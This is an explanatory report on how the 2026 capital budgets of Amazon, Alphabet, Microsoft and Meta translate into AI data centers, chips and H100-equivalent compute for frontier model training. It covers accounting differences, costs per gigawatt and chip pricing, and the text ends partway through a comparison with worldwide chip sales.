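# What Big Tech's 2026 capital spending means for AI compute supply and frontier model training

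## What capital spending is and how AI compute is counted

In late January and early February 2026, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon and Meta told investors how much they expected to spend that year on data centers, computer equipment and other long-lived assets. With Microsoft's expected spending included, the total was about $650 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech to Spend $650 Billion This Year as AI Race Intensifies* (2026). Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) compared that total with $359 billion in 2025 and $31 billion a decade earlier. Most of the money was for artificial intelligence. By October, the companies had raised their combined plans to $720–740 billion.

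All four are hyperscalers, companies that run data centers at very large scale. Some counts also include Oracle. Their data centers supply much of the world's compute, the capacity to carry out the calculations that train and run AI models. Training the most capable models takes a great deal of compute, and only a few organizations, known as frontier developers, attempt it: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). It is hard to tell how much of the $650 billion will become compute that these developers can train on, because the money also pays for ordinary cloud services, advertising systems and buildings that will stand empty for a year or more.

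The total is an estimate, since Microsoft gave no forecast for the calendar year. Fortune (2026) put Microsoft's capital spending for July to December 2025, the first half of its financial year, at $72.4 billion, which doubles to about $145 billion. In Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call*, finance chief Anat Ashkenazi forecast $175–185 billion. Meta (2026) expected $115–135 billion and Amazon (2026) about $200 billion. Adding the middle of each range to the Amazon and Microsoft figures gives $650 billion. Other assumptions give different totals, and a separate Fortune article that week arrived at just over $630 billion.

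### Capital expenditure, operating expense and depreciation

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on assets that last for years, such as servers, buildings and power equipment. Operating expenses are the costs of running the business in the current period, such as wages, electricity and rent. Meta forecast its 2026 capex separately from its total expenses. It expected those expenses to be $162–169 billion, including the cost of cloud capacity it rents from other companies.

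A company's capex records what it bought, which is a poor guide to how much compute it uses, because companies can rent chips from each other. Meta, for example, has signed deals to rent chips from Google. Google's purchase of those chips is part of Google's capex, while Meta's rent is an operating expense and does not appear in Meta's capex. Adding up the four budgets therefore does not count the chips twice.

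The companies also differ slightly in how they count finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $37.5 billion for the last quarter of 2025, including $6.7 billion of finance leases, mostly for large data center sites. It paid $29.9 billion in cash for property and equipment that quarter. For finance leases, Meta counts only the principal it repays during the year, about $2.5 billion in 2025.

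Some of this capital spending has little to do with AI, and some of it adds no capacity. Amazon's $200 billion covers the whole company, and chief executive Andy Jassy named robotics and low-orbit satellites among the reasons for it. Microsoft spends part of its budget replacing servers and networking equipment at the end of their useful lives.

Companies spread the cost of a server over the years they expect to use it, and the amount charged against profit each year is called depreciation. A company that pays $6 billion for servers and expects six years of use records a cost of $1 billion a year, even though it may have paid the supplier in full at the start. Microsoft depreciates its servers over six years. In a letter to shareholders, Jassy gave Amazon's figures as five to six years for chips, servers and networking gear and more than 30 for data centers. Alphabet's buildings can last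 40 years or longer.

When capital spending grows quickly, depreciation lags far behind it. In 2025, Meta spent $72.2 billion on capex and recorded $18.6 billion of depreciation and amortization. Alphabet spent $91.4 billion and recorded $21.1 billion of depreciation, up 38% from the year before. Most of the cost of the 2026 purchases will therefore reduce profits in 2027 and later.

A chip's accounting life also differs from how long developers use it to train frontier models. *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research organization Epoch AI, gives a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip design and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A company that buys the chip a year after release therefore has less time to use it for frontier training. Older chips keep working, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors that the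 company uses software to run even the latest models on its aging equipment.

### Why this year's dollar may be next year's compute

A data center needs land, a power connection, a building and cooling before its chips can run, and its owner pays for much of this in advance. Jassy wrote in his letter that Amazon spends the money 6 to 24 months before it starts billing customers, depending on the component. He expected much of the 2026 spending on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, to bring in money only in 2027 and 2028.

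Spending on short-lived assets such as servers adds computing capacity sooner than spending on long-lived assets such as buildings. About 60% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in 2025 went to servers and 40% to data centers and networking equipment, and its chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, expected a similar split in 2026. At Microsoft, roughly two thirds of capex in the last quarter of 2025 went to short-lived assets, mainly processors. Servers that a company buys in 2026 can go into a data hall it paid for in 2025 and start work within months, but a hall begun in 2026 may not receive its first servers until 2027 or 2028. When asked how Alphabet would close the gap between demand and capacity in 2026, its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said this depended on what the company had done in prior years, and he expected supply to stay short all year.

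### What hyperscalers do with their data centers

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who owns the world's AI chips, sorts the hyperscalers' use of their AI compute into three broad categories. They rent it to cloud customers. They give it to their own AI labs for research, training and running models. They also use it in their products, for example to choose which posts and ads a person sees on Facebook or to write the AI summaries in Google Search. Epoch AI does not know which category is the largest.

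The companies have disclosed a little about how they divide their compute. Ashkenazi expected just over half of Alphabet's machine-learning compute to go to its cloud business in 2026. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said the company first meets demand from its own Copilot products, then supplies its research and development teams, and gives what remains to customers of Azure, its cloud. Azure's revenue grew 39% in the last quarter of 2025. Hood said growth would have been above 40% if Microsoft had given Azure all the GPUs that came online in the previous two quarters.

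Much of the hyperscalers' spending reaches frontier developers through rentals, because OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. Anthropic trains its Claude models on Project Rainier, a cluster of more than 500,000 chips that Amazon paid for and counts in its own capex. Epoch AI therefore keeps a second set of estimates, described in its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), of how much compute the leading developers use, regardless of who owns it.

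### Units: FLOP, H100-equivalents and gigawatts

AI chips, or accelerators, are processors built to do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. Nvidia sells the most. Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium are custom chips, meaning a cloud company designed them itself. Chips differ widely in speed, so the number of chips alone is a poor measure of capacity.

The basic unit of AI compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is the number of operations it can do per second (FLOP/s). The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. A developer can reach the same total with many chips in a few weeks or with fewer chips in several months.

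A chip's speed also depends on how precisely it handles numbers. Using fewer bits per number makes calculations less precise but faster, and as a rough rule, halving the bits doubles the operations per second. Manufacturers can therefore quote several speeds for one chip. Microsoft advertises its Maia 200 at more than 10 petaFLOPS (10 million billion operations per second) with 4-bit numbers. By that rule, it would reach about 5 petaFLOPS with 8-bit numbers.

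An H100-equivalent, or H100e, puts different chips on one scale. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips:

H100e = number of chips × (peak 8-bit speed of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit speed of an H100)

Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100e. For chips that cannot do 8-bit arithmetic, Epoch AI uses their 16-bit speed instead. The world's stock of AI chips had passed 15 million H100e by the time Epoch AI published *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

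The unit's weakness is that it uses peak speed, the datasheet figure that a chip reaches only under ideal conditions. In a large cluster, a chip spends part of its time waiting for data from its memory or from other chips. *Transformative AI and Compute*, an essay series on computing and AI, lists this first among the shortcomings of such measures. An H100 has a peak of about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, or 1.7 × 10²⁰ a day. If it averages 40% of peak, it performs about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations a day.

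H100e also leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal when a finished model is answering users. According to a November 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that accounts for both, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. H100e alone therefore understates that year's gain for this kind of work by a wide margin. The totals also run ahead of the number of chips in use, because they mostly count chips on delivery, often to a company that assembles servers.

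Companies that build data centers more often measure capacity in gigawatts (GW), or billions of watts, of available electrical power. AWS added 3.9 GW in 2025 across its whole cloud, not just for AI chips. Microsoft added nearly 1 GW in the last quarter of that year.

A current AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load. The servers around the chips, the network and the cooling also need power, and Epoch AI estimates that a facility draws roughly twice the rated power of its AI chips. A 1 GW site would therefore hold about 500,000 chips. Some power figures, including those in Epoch AI's ownership data, cover only the chips, so comparisons between sources can be off by the same factor of two.

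A gigawatt also supports more computing each year, because leading chips have become about 40% more energy-efficient annually. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, does roughly three times as much computation per watt as its A100, from 2020. Two sites with the same power can therefore differ severalfold in H100e if one uses older chips. The price of computation has fallen at about the same rate as its energy use. As a result, each dollar spent on AI chips has required roughly the same amount of power from year to year, so a bigger chip budget needs a proportionally bigger power supply.

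### Training, research compute and inference

Developers use only some of their compute for training, the computation that produces a new model. Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other material from very large datasets. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model attempts tasks, and the developer's software adjusts it based on how well it does.

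Research compute goes to experiments and trial runs. Before a developer commits a large cluster to one design for months, its researchers test many designs at smaller scale, and most of those never become products. The final training run of a released model is counted separately, so a developer's total spending on research and training can be much larger than the cost of any one model's final run.

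Inference is the computation used to run a trained model, whether to answer a question or carry out a long task. Each training run ends, but inference continues as long as people use the model, and it grows with the number of users and the length of their tasks.

Training and inference sometimes overlap. During reinforcement learning, the model generates many attempts, which takes the same kind of computation as inference. Microsoft planned to use its Maia 200 chip both for inference in its products and to produce synthetic data (training material written by a model) for its own AI researchers. The chips do similar work in both cases, but only the synthetic data is used to train a new model.

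### From dollars to better models

Between a capital budget and a more capable model lie several conversions:

1. Dollars become chips, after the company has paid for buildings, networking and its other businesses.
2. Chips become running capacity when they are in place, connected and supplied with power.
3. Frontier developers obtain a share of that capacity, as owners, as divisions of the owner or as tenants.
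4. Developers put a share of what they hold into training, and the rest into research and inference.
5. Larger training runs produce better models, to a degree that only experience can establish.

If capital spending doubles and everything else stays the same, training compute also doubles after a delay. In practice, chip prices change, a power shortage can leave chips idle, and a developer with a popular product may have to give more of its capacity to inference just as its total supply grows. Even when training compute does double, the resulting model is not twice as good in any agreed sense.

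## The 2026 budgets of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta

The four companies' combined forecast for 2026 capital spending rose from about $650 billion in February to $720–740 billion in October. They spent about $210 billion in the third quarter. Most of the figures below come from *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), a quarterly tally of the companies' earnings reports. Microsoft's first entry is the estimate described in the previous section.

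Capital spending in billions of dollars:

| Company | Forecast for 2026, January–February | Forecast, July | Forecast, October | Actual spending, July–September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | about 200 | about 220 | about 220 | 78.7 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | none (estimate: 145) | 175 | about 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 | 34.9 |
| Total | about 650 | 720–745 | 720–740 | 210.2 |

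Most of the increase had come by July. Amazon raised its plan by 10% that month. Alphabet, which had already raised its range to $180–190 billion, raised it again to $195–205 billion. Just before that July announcement, analysts' average forecast was $187.8 billion (S&P Global, 2026). The October changes were small. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, and Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late delivering capacity to it.

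Using the middle of each range, the total rose by about $80 billion between February and October. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which had given forecasts in February, raised them by about $55 billion in all, with Amazon and Alphabet adding $20 billion each and Meta $15 billion. Microsoft accounts for the other $25 billion, which comes more from a poor estimate than from a change of plan. The $145 billion estimate assumed that its spending would stay at the level of late 2025. Microsoft (2026) told investors in April that it had spent $31.9 billion from January to March, and it spent another $41 billion from April to June. Its spending for the financial year that ended in June 2026 came to $145.3 billion, almost exactly the estimate, but the calendar year replaces the second half of 2025 with the second half of 2026, when Microsoft was spending much more.

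By the end of September, the four companies had spent just over $515 billion, which leaves $205–225 billion for the last quarter if their forecasts hold. Alphabet would have to spend $63–73 billion and Meta $49–59 billion, far more than either has ever spent in a quarter. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Hood expected Microsoft to spend more than $50 billion. That leaves $40–50 billion for Amazon, well below its third-quarter spending. Amazon repeated its forecast of about $220 billion when it reported that quarter, so it either expects its spending to fall sharply or will exceed the forecast.

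### Why published totals differ

The low ends of the October forecasts add up to $720 billion, the midpoints to $730 billion and the high ends to $740 billion. Published totals of $725 billion and $740 billion can therefore describe the same plans. Herrera (2026), in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit*, avoided this ambiguity by writing that the four would spend more than $700 billion. Adding Oracle raises any of these totals by tens of billions of dollars.

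Which year is used for Microsoft makes a larger difference. A total that uses its financial year ending June 2026 is about $25 billion lower than one that uses calendar 2026. Oracle's financial year ends in May, so totals that include it have the same problem.

Published totals for the four companies' capital spending in 2025 include $381 billion and $410 billion, and $410 billion is the better figure for the calendar year. The lower total probably combines the other companies' calendar year with Microsoft's financial year to June 2025. Amazon spent $128 billion in 2025, Alphabet $91.4 billion and Meta $72.2 billion, or about $292 billion together. That leaves about $118 billion for Microsoft under the higher total and about $89 billion under the lower one. Microsoft spent $72.4 billion in the second half of 2025, so the lower figure would leave less than $17 billion for the first half, which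 is implausibly little given that it spent $35 billion between July and September.

Axios's 2025 total of $359 billion implies only about $67 billion for Microsoft, less than the company spent in six months, so it must use a narrower definition of capital spending or cover an earlier period. Spending of $730 billion in 2026 would be an increase of 78% from a 2025 total of $410 billion, but 103% from $359 billion.

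Finance leases explain some of the smaller differences, because Microsoft counts the full value of a lease in capex when the lease starts but pays the rent over many years. In the quarter to June, Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion, including $5.6 billion of finance leases, and paid $35.8 billion in cash for property and equipment. The gap between the two totals differs slightly from the value of the leases because Microsoft also counts equipment when it arrives and may pay for it in a later quarter.

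Microsoft spent $39.4 billion in cash in the third quarter, according to the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), so its capex over the first nine months of 2026 was about $12 billion higher than the cash it paid. Large leases also make single quarters hard to interpret. Microsoft's capex fell from $37.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $31.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Hood attributed the drop to the usual unevenness of construction and the timing of finance leases.

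Amazon's third-quarter figures show a similar gap. Fitzgerald's $78.7 billion includes finance leases, while *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会* (鲍, 2026), a Chinese account of Amazon's earnings call, gives $75.9 billion. Amazon's $220 billion forecast is for cash spending, so the lower figure is the right comparison. Alphabet's $51.4 billion is the cash it paid for property and equipment. Using cash figures for Amazon and Microsoft lowers the four companies' third-quarter total by 4%, from $210 billion to about $202 billion.

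### AI, ordinary cloud servers and buildings

Amazon's budget contains the most spending unrelated to AI, because Amazon also runs shops, warehouses and a delivery network. AWS spent $51.1 billion in the third quarter. That is 65% of Amazon's total, based on Fitzgerald's figures for both, although Fitzgerald puts the share at over 73%.

AWS's share of Amazon's capital spending varies considerably by quarter. Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that AWS spent about $43 billion of Amazon's $55 billion in the second quarter, or 79%. Spending outside AWS rose from about $11 billion to $28 billion in the third quarter, which accounts for most of the increase in Amazon's total. If AWS accounts for 65–79% of Amazon's $220 billion in capital spending for the full year, it will receive $143–174 billion.

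AI accounts for a larger share of the growth in Amazon's spending than of the total. In its third-quarter release, Amazon (2026) reported that its purchases of property and equipment, net of sales and incentives, rose by $94.8 billion over twelve months, which it attributed mainly to AI. Its cash-flow figures imply an increase from about $116 billion to $211 billion. The $116 billion included some AI data centers, but also warehouses and ordinary servers that Amazon would have needed anyway.

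AWS does not spend all of its money on AI either, because cloud companies also rent out storage, databases and general-purpose servers, which use central processing units (CPUs) rather than AI chips. Microsoft also buys both kinds of equipment. About two thirds of its capex in the quarter to June went to short-lived assets, which Hood described as mainly CPUs and GPUs, the graphics processors that serve as AI chips. She said that customers increasingly use AI and non-AI equipment together.

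That makes it hard to separate AI spending from the rest. An AI agent that searches a company's files or runs a program uses ordinary servers as well as the chips that run the model. Microsoft's Nadella told investors in July that CPUs matter as much as GPUs for running agents. Amazon's Jassy said that customers who spend more on AI also use more ordinary computing, storage and networking. Some of the spending on ordinary servers is therefore driven by demand for AI, but these servers add almost nothing to the compute available for training models.

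Alphabet gives the clearest breakdown of spending on equipment and buildings. Ashkenazi said the "vast majority" of its third-quarter spending went to technical infrastructure to support AI. About 65% of that infrastructure spending was for servers and networking equipment, which Alphabet expects to use for six years. The other 35% was for data centers, which have useful lives of 7 to 40 years. If Alphabet had spent its entire $51.4 billion on technical infrastructure, about $33 billion would have gone to servers and networking equipment and $18 billion to data centers.

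The 65% is not directly comparable with the 60% that Alphabet gave for servers in 2025, because the company then grouped networking equipment with data centers and now groups it with servers. The apparent shift from buildings to computers may come only from this change.

According to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026), a Chinese report on Microsoft's results, short-lived assets rose to about three quarters of the company's capital spending in the third quarter, or roughly $34 billion of $45.2 billion. The rest goes to assets that Microsoft expects to use for 15 years or more. A building can house two or more generations of servers, so this spending will support computing well after 2026 if Microsoft can afford to keep buying new machines.

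The four companies spent roughly $125 billion on servers and networking in the third quarter, or 60% of their $210 billion in capital spending, if AWS and Meta spent two thirds of their capex on this equipment. That share is close to the proportions at Alphabet and Microsoft. The estimate leaves out Amazon's spending outside AWS, and it could easily be off by $10 billion because the shares for AWS and Meta are assumptions. It also includes CPUs, memory, storage and network switches, so the amount spent on AI chips is smaller still.

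### Capacity that the budgets leave out

The companies also rent data centers and chips under operating leases, which don't count as capex. Hood told investors in both April and July that growing payments on these leases had held back Microsoft's cash flow.

Equipment that one of the four uses but a smaller cloud company owns is missing from the four-company total. The total therefore understates the capacity the four can use, and their capital budgets do not show by how much.

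These figures also exclude leases that have not begun. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports from Alphabet's quarterly filing that, at the end of September, the company had signed $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that had not yet started. Alphabet had also given $98.5 billion of guarantees and similar backing for other companies' data centers and power equipment. In some cases, it pays only if a data center's tenant fails to. This backing helps other companies build data centers, but Alphabet may never have to spend any of the money.

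Alphabet's purchase commitments were far larger, at $924.4 billion. These contracts cover future supplies such as chips, servers and electricity, but also video rights, so they are a poor measure of planned AI spending. Some of the money will appear in Alphabet's capex when the equipment arrives.

A joint venture can keep most of a data center's cost out of a company's capex, even when the center is built for that company. Meta owns 20% of two projects in Louisiana and Texas, which are expected to cost a combined $41 billion, and will rent the finished sites from 2028 and 2029. Its partners' 80% share, about $33 billion, does not count as Meta's capex.

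Alphabet now sells complete systems of its own AI chips, called TPUs, to other companies, and it counts the hardware it holds for sale as inventory. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) reports that this inventory grew from $2.4 billion at the end of 2025 to $13.3 billion in September 2026. Ashkenazi linked the growth to TPU sales. The systems will add to the world's supply of compute, but they will appear in the buyers' capital budgets, not Alphabet's.

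### How much of the increase is higher prices

Some of the extra money pays for more expensive components. Hood said in July that higher component prices had raised Microsoft's spending in the June quarter, and in October she again cited the cost of memory and storage. The whole computer industry is paying more for memory. Microsoft reported in April that PC makers were building up stocks because memory prices were rising. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta use the same kinds of parts in their servers, so their costs have presumably risen too.

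It is harder to say how much of the upward revision this explains. Alphabet, for example, had spent $80.6 billion in the first half of the year when it raised its forecast in July. The midpoint of its previous forecast left about $104 billion for the second half, and the new forecast added $15 billion. If 65% of that $104 billion was for servers and networking, their average price would have had to rise by 22% to account for the whole increase. A 10% rise would account for a little under half of it, and a 5% rise for about a quarter.

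If memory and storage made up a fifth of a server's cost, their prices would have to more than double to raise the total by 22%. Sharp rises in memory prices could therefore explain a large part of Alphabet's revision, but probably not all of it unless other components also became much more expensive.

The companies also appear to be buying more equipment. S&P Global attributed Alphabet's spending to an expansion of data centers, AI chips and networking to meet demand from Search, Google Cloud and the Gemini models. Microsoft added about a gigawatt of capacity in each of the first two quarters of 2026 and still could not meet demand. But Microsoft had paid for much of that capacity earlier, so the additions do not show how much equipment it is buying with its 2026 budget.

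The three companies that raised their February forecasts added about 11% to them, most likely because of both higher prices and larger orders. The companies' statements do not show how much each contributed, but the amount of equipment they expected to buy probably grew by less than 11%. Price changes also affect the split between servers and buildings. Short-lived assets made up a larger share of Microsoft's spending in the third quarter partly because memory and storage cost more. When component prices rise, a company can spend a larger share of its budget on servers without buying more of them.

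## How many chips the money buys

Published cost estimates for one gigawatt of AI data center capacity range from $35 billion to $60 billion. Most of the difference comes from which chip generation each estimate assumes, and some from how it counts a gigawatt. Building, power equipment and cooling costs are roughly the same whichever chips are installed.

### The cost of one gigawatt

Bernstein, an investment research firm, based its $35 billion estimate on a site full of Nvidia's GB200 systems, part of the Blackwell generation released in late 2024. Each rack, a cabinet of linked servers, holds 72 GPUs. According to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), Bernstein put the cost per rack at $5.9 million, with $3.4 million for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around it. At that price, $35 billion pays for about 5,900 racks, or 427,000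 GPUs.

| Component | Share of cost | Billions of dollars per GW |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 39% | 13.7 |
| Networking | 13% | 4.6 |
| CPUs | 3% | 1.1 |
| Storage | 1–1.5% | 0.4–0.5 |
| Mechanical and electrical systems | about 33% | about 11.6 |
| Remainder, including the building itself | about 10% | about 3.6 |

Power equipment makes up much of the mechanical and electrical cost. Generators and turbines take about 6% of the total budget, transformers 5% and backup power supplies 4%. Cooling takes another 4%.

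Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, costs more per gigawatt. Young Liu, chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn, put the figure at up to $47 billion, according to Mujtaba's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Liu's example has 3,557 racks at $9.1 million each, which comes to $32 billion and leaves about $15 billion for everything else. Bernstein's estimate for physical infrastructure is also about $15 billion, so nearly all of the difference between $35 billion and $47 billion comes from the cost of the computers. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts US construction without hardware lower, at about $4 billion for 400 megawatts, or $10 billion per gigawatt.

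Nvidia's own estimate is the highest. In *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Accelerated Computing*, Huang told Stratechery that a gigawatt site costs "probably $50, $60 billion". Bernstein suspected that Nvidia was thinking of later, more expensive chips, and Huang's more recent figures support this. According to 鲍, Huang said on an August 2026 earnings call that Nvidia's potential revenue per gigawatt was about $18 billion for the older Hopper generation, $25 billion for Blackwell and $40 billion for Vera Rubin. Adding $15 billion for the site to $40 billion of Nvidia equipment gives $55 billion.

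That is hard to reconcile with Foxconn's figure of $47 billion, which would leave only $7 billion for the site if Nvidia received $40 billion. Foxconn's rack price may exclude some of the networking between racks. The two companies may also mean different things by a gigawatt.

A Blackwell site can cost $35 billion or $47 billion per gigawatt, depending on whether the gigawatt covers the whole site or only the racks. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (Van Berkel, 2026) divides a gigawatt among 8,000 Blackwell racks that draw 120 kilowatts each, which leaves almost nothing for cooling or other equipment. Bernstein's figures allow 169 kilowatts per rack. At Bernstein's price per rack, those 8,000 racks would cost $47 billion.

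Electricity adds little to the cost of owning and running a site. Bernstein and Foxconn both put the annual bill at $1.3 billion per gigawatt, with Bernstein assuming 15 cents per kilowatt-hour. Epoch AI assumes 8.34 cents for a Blackwell site whose servers run at 71% of capacity on average, so electricity makes up about $0.6 billion of the site's $8.5 billion total annual cost. That total depends far more on how long the hardware lasts than on the price of power. It is about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

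### The share that goes to chips

Estimates of the share that goes to chips range from under 40% to almost 70%, partly because they count different things. Bernstein's 39% covers only GPUs. Adding CPUs, storage and networking brings computing hardware to about 58% of the cost. Complete racks account for 69% of Foxconn's total, because a Vera Rubin rack costs much more than a Blackwell rack while the site costs about the same.

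Van Berkel puts electrical infrastructure at 40–45% of the cost, which would make it the largest item, and compute hardware at only 35–40%. This breakdown is the least reliable of the three. Its percentages add up to more than 100% even at the low end of every range, and the low-end costs add up to $39.5 billion rather than the stated $35 billion. It also conflicts with Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, which identifies computing equipment as the biggest expense.

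A large part of the money spent on GPUs is Nvidia's profit. Bernstein estimated that about 29% of all spending on an AI data center went to Nvidia's gross profit, which is its revenue minus the cost of making its products. That gives the hyperscalers a strong reason to design their own chips.

### Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon Trainium

Google designs its TPUs with the chip company Broadcom, which has them manufactured and sells them to Google. Amazon's chip division, Annapurna Labs, does more of the Trainium design work in-house. Both companies therefore pay much less per chip than they would pay Nvidia. Epoch AI estimated the prices below, and the last column divides each price by the chip's speed.

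| Chip | Price per chip | Speed in H100e | Price per H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (2025 price) | about $25,600 | 1 | about $25,600 |
| Nvidia GB200 | $33,000–42,000 | 2.5 | $13,000–17,000 |
| Nvidia GB300 | $38,000–49,000 | 2.5 | $15,000–20,000 |
| Google TPUv7 | $9,800–14,700 | 2.3 | $4,300–6,400 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | about $4,000 | 0.66 | about $6,000 |

On peak speed alone, a dollar buys roughly two to four times as much compute in TPUv7 or Trainium2 chips as in Blackwell chips. The table somewhat exaggerates this advantage because Nvidia's prices include some server parts, while the TPU price covers only the chip module. The chip prices also exclude what Google and Amazon spend on chip designers and software engineers.

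Most of the price difference comes from profit margins. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the GPU inside a GB200 system, costs about $6,400 to make, while a TPUv7 costs $4,600–5,500. Nvidia keeps roughly 75% of its selling price as gross profit, so it would charge about $25,600 for a chip that costs $6,400 to make. Broadcom's margin on TPUs is probably closer to 60%, which would price the same chip at $16,000.

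The percentage saving is much smaller for a whole data center, because the site still needs a building, power and cooling. Bernstein found that custom chips cut the total cost by about 19%, which lets a company build 23% more capacity for the same money. Epoch AI's prices suggest a larger saving. If custom chips cost a third as much as GPUs of the same speed, and GPUs make up 39% of the total cost, the site costs 26% less and a company can build 35% more capacity for the same money.

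TPUs also use power efficiently. Google's largest TPUv7 system links 9,216 chips and draws nearly 10 megawatts, or about 0.47 kilowatts per H100e, compared with about 0.66 for a Blackwell rack. Vera Rubin appears to need about half as much power as Blackwell for the same peak speed, based on the number of racks that Foxconn and Bernstein fit into a gigawatt. Trainium2 is harder to compare because Amazon does not publish a power rating for it.

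*The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that Amazon's Trainium3, the successor to Trainium2, also delivered more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300 in InferenceX, a set of tests that run AI models on different chips. These results are better evidence of Amazon's cost advantage than specifications, but they cover inference and not training. Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 to other companies in 2027, but those companies may save less than Amazon does because they will have to pay any margin it adds.

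### Gains from one chip generation to the next

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that, over the long run, AI chips provide about 30% more compute per dollar each year. A new chip generation can bring several years' gains at once. In 2025, when Blackwell replaced Hopper, newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold while hyperscalers' capital spending grew about 70%, so each dollar bought nearly 60% more compute than in 2024.

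The gain in 2026 was probably smaller. GB300 systems, which had become Nvidia's main product by late 2025, cost more than GB200 systems and have about the same 8-bit speed. The extra money pays largely for memory, which helps run large models but does not count toward H100e.

Nvidia rates a Vera Rubin rack at about 1.2 exaFLOP/s (1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second) with 8-bit numbers, compared with 0.36 exaFLOP/s for a Blackwell rack. An H100 reaches 1,979 teraFLOP/s, the reference speed that Epoch AI uses, so a Vera Rubin rack equals about 606 H100 equivalents (H100e) and a Blackwell rack about 182.

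At Foxconn's price, the hardware in a Vera Rubin rack costs about $15,000 per H100e, compared with Bernstein's figure of $18,700 for Blackwell. The new generation therefore provides about 25% more compute per dollar of hardware. The gain for a whole site is nearly 50%, because a building that costs about the same now holds twice as much compute.

Higher memory prices will offset some of this. Nvidia warned in August that memory costs had risen more than it expected, and that its gross margin would fall to 71–72% in the quarter ending in January 2027. It planned to adjust its prices from the following quarter. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, also links the new pricing to rising costs. Buyers may therefore get less additional compute per dollar in 2027 than the chips' specifications suggest.

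### From the 2026 budgets to H100-equivalents

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much compute the four companies' 2026 budgets could buy. It takes three steps:

1. The midpoint of the October guidance is $730 billion. If 75% goes to AI data centers and their equipment, the AI budget is about $548 billion.
2. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that pays for 13.7 GW.
3. At 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt, 13.7 GW holds about 15 million H100e.

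No company discloses what share of its capital spending goes to AI, so the 75% is an assumption that leaves room for Amazon's warehouses and ordinary cloud servers. The $40 billion lies between Bernstein's and Foxconn's estimates, but closer to Bernstein's because Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin systems only in the quarter that ended in October.

A gigawatt powers 5,900 Blackwell racks of 182 H100e each, or about 1.1 million H100e. The average for chips already in use is lower. Epoch AI converts the 1.9 GW that OpenAI used at the end of 2025 into about 1.7 million H100e, or 0.9 million per gigawatt, because some of those chips were older. A site full of Vera Rubin racks would hold about 2.2 million H100e per gigawatt.

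The table below changes the central estimate one assumption at a time, except in the last two rows, which change the cost and the chips together.

| Assumption | Gigawatts | Millions of H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate | 13.7 | 15 |
| AI share of 60% | 11.0 | 12 |
| AI share of 90% | 16.4 | 18 |
| $35 billion per GW | 15.6 | 17 |
| $60 billion per GW | 9.1 | 10 |
| 0.9 million H100e per GW | 13.7 | 12 |
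| All Vera Rubin, at $47 billion per GW | 11.6 | 26 |
| All Vera Rubin, at $60 billion per GW | 9.1 | 20 |

The choice of chip affects the result most, while the $720–740 billion range in the guidance moves it by only about 0.2 million H100e in either direction. A more expensive gigawatt can hold more compute, so the row that combines $60 billion per gigawatt with Blackwell chips is unrealistic. A company paying that much is almost certainly buying faster chips, and would get about 20 million H100e rather than 10 million.

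The 13.7 GW is the capacity that the money could pay for, and much of it will open after 2026.

### Comparison with worldwide chip sales

Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales provide a separate check. Companies had bought about 20 million H100e worldwide by the end of 2025, roughly triple the total a year earlier. That implies sales of about 13 million H100e during 2025, though Epoch AI elsewhere gives a more cautious figure of over 10 million.

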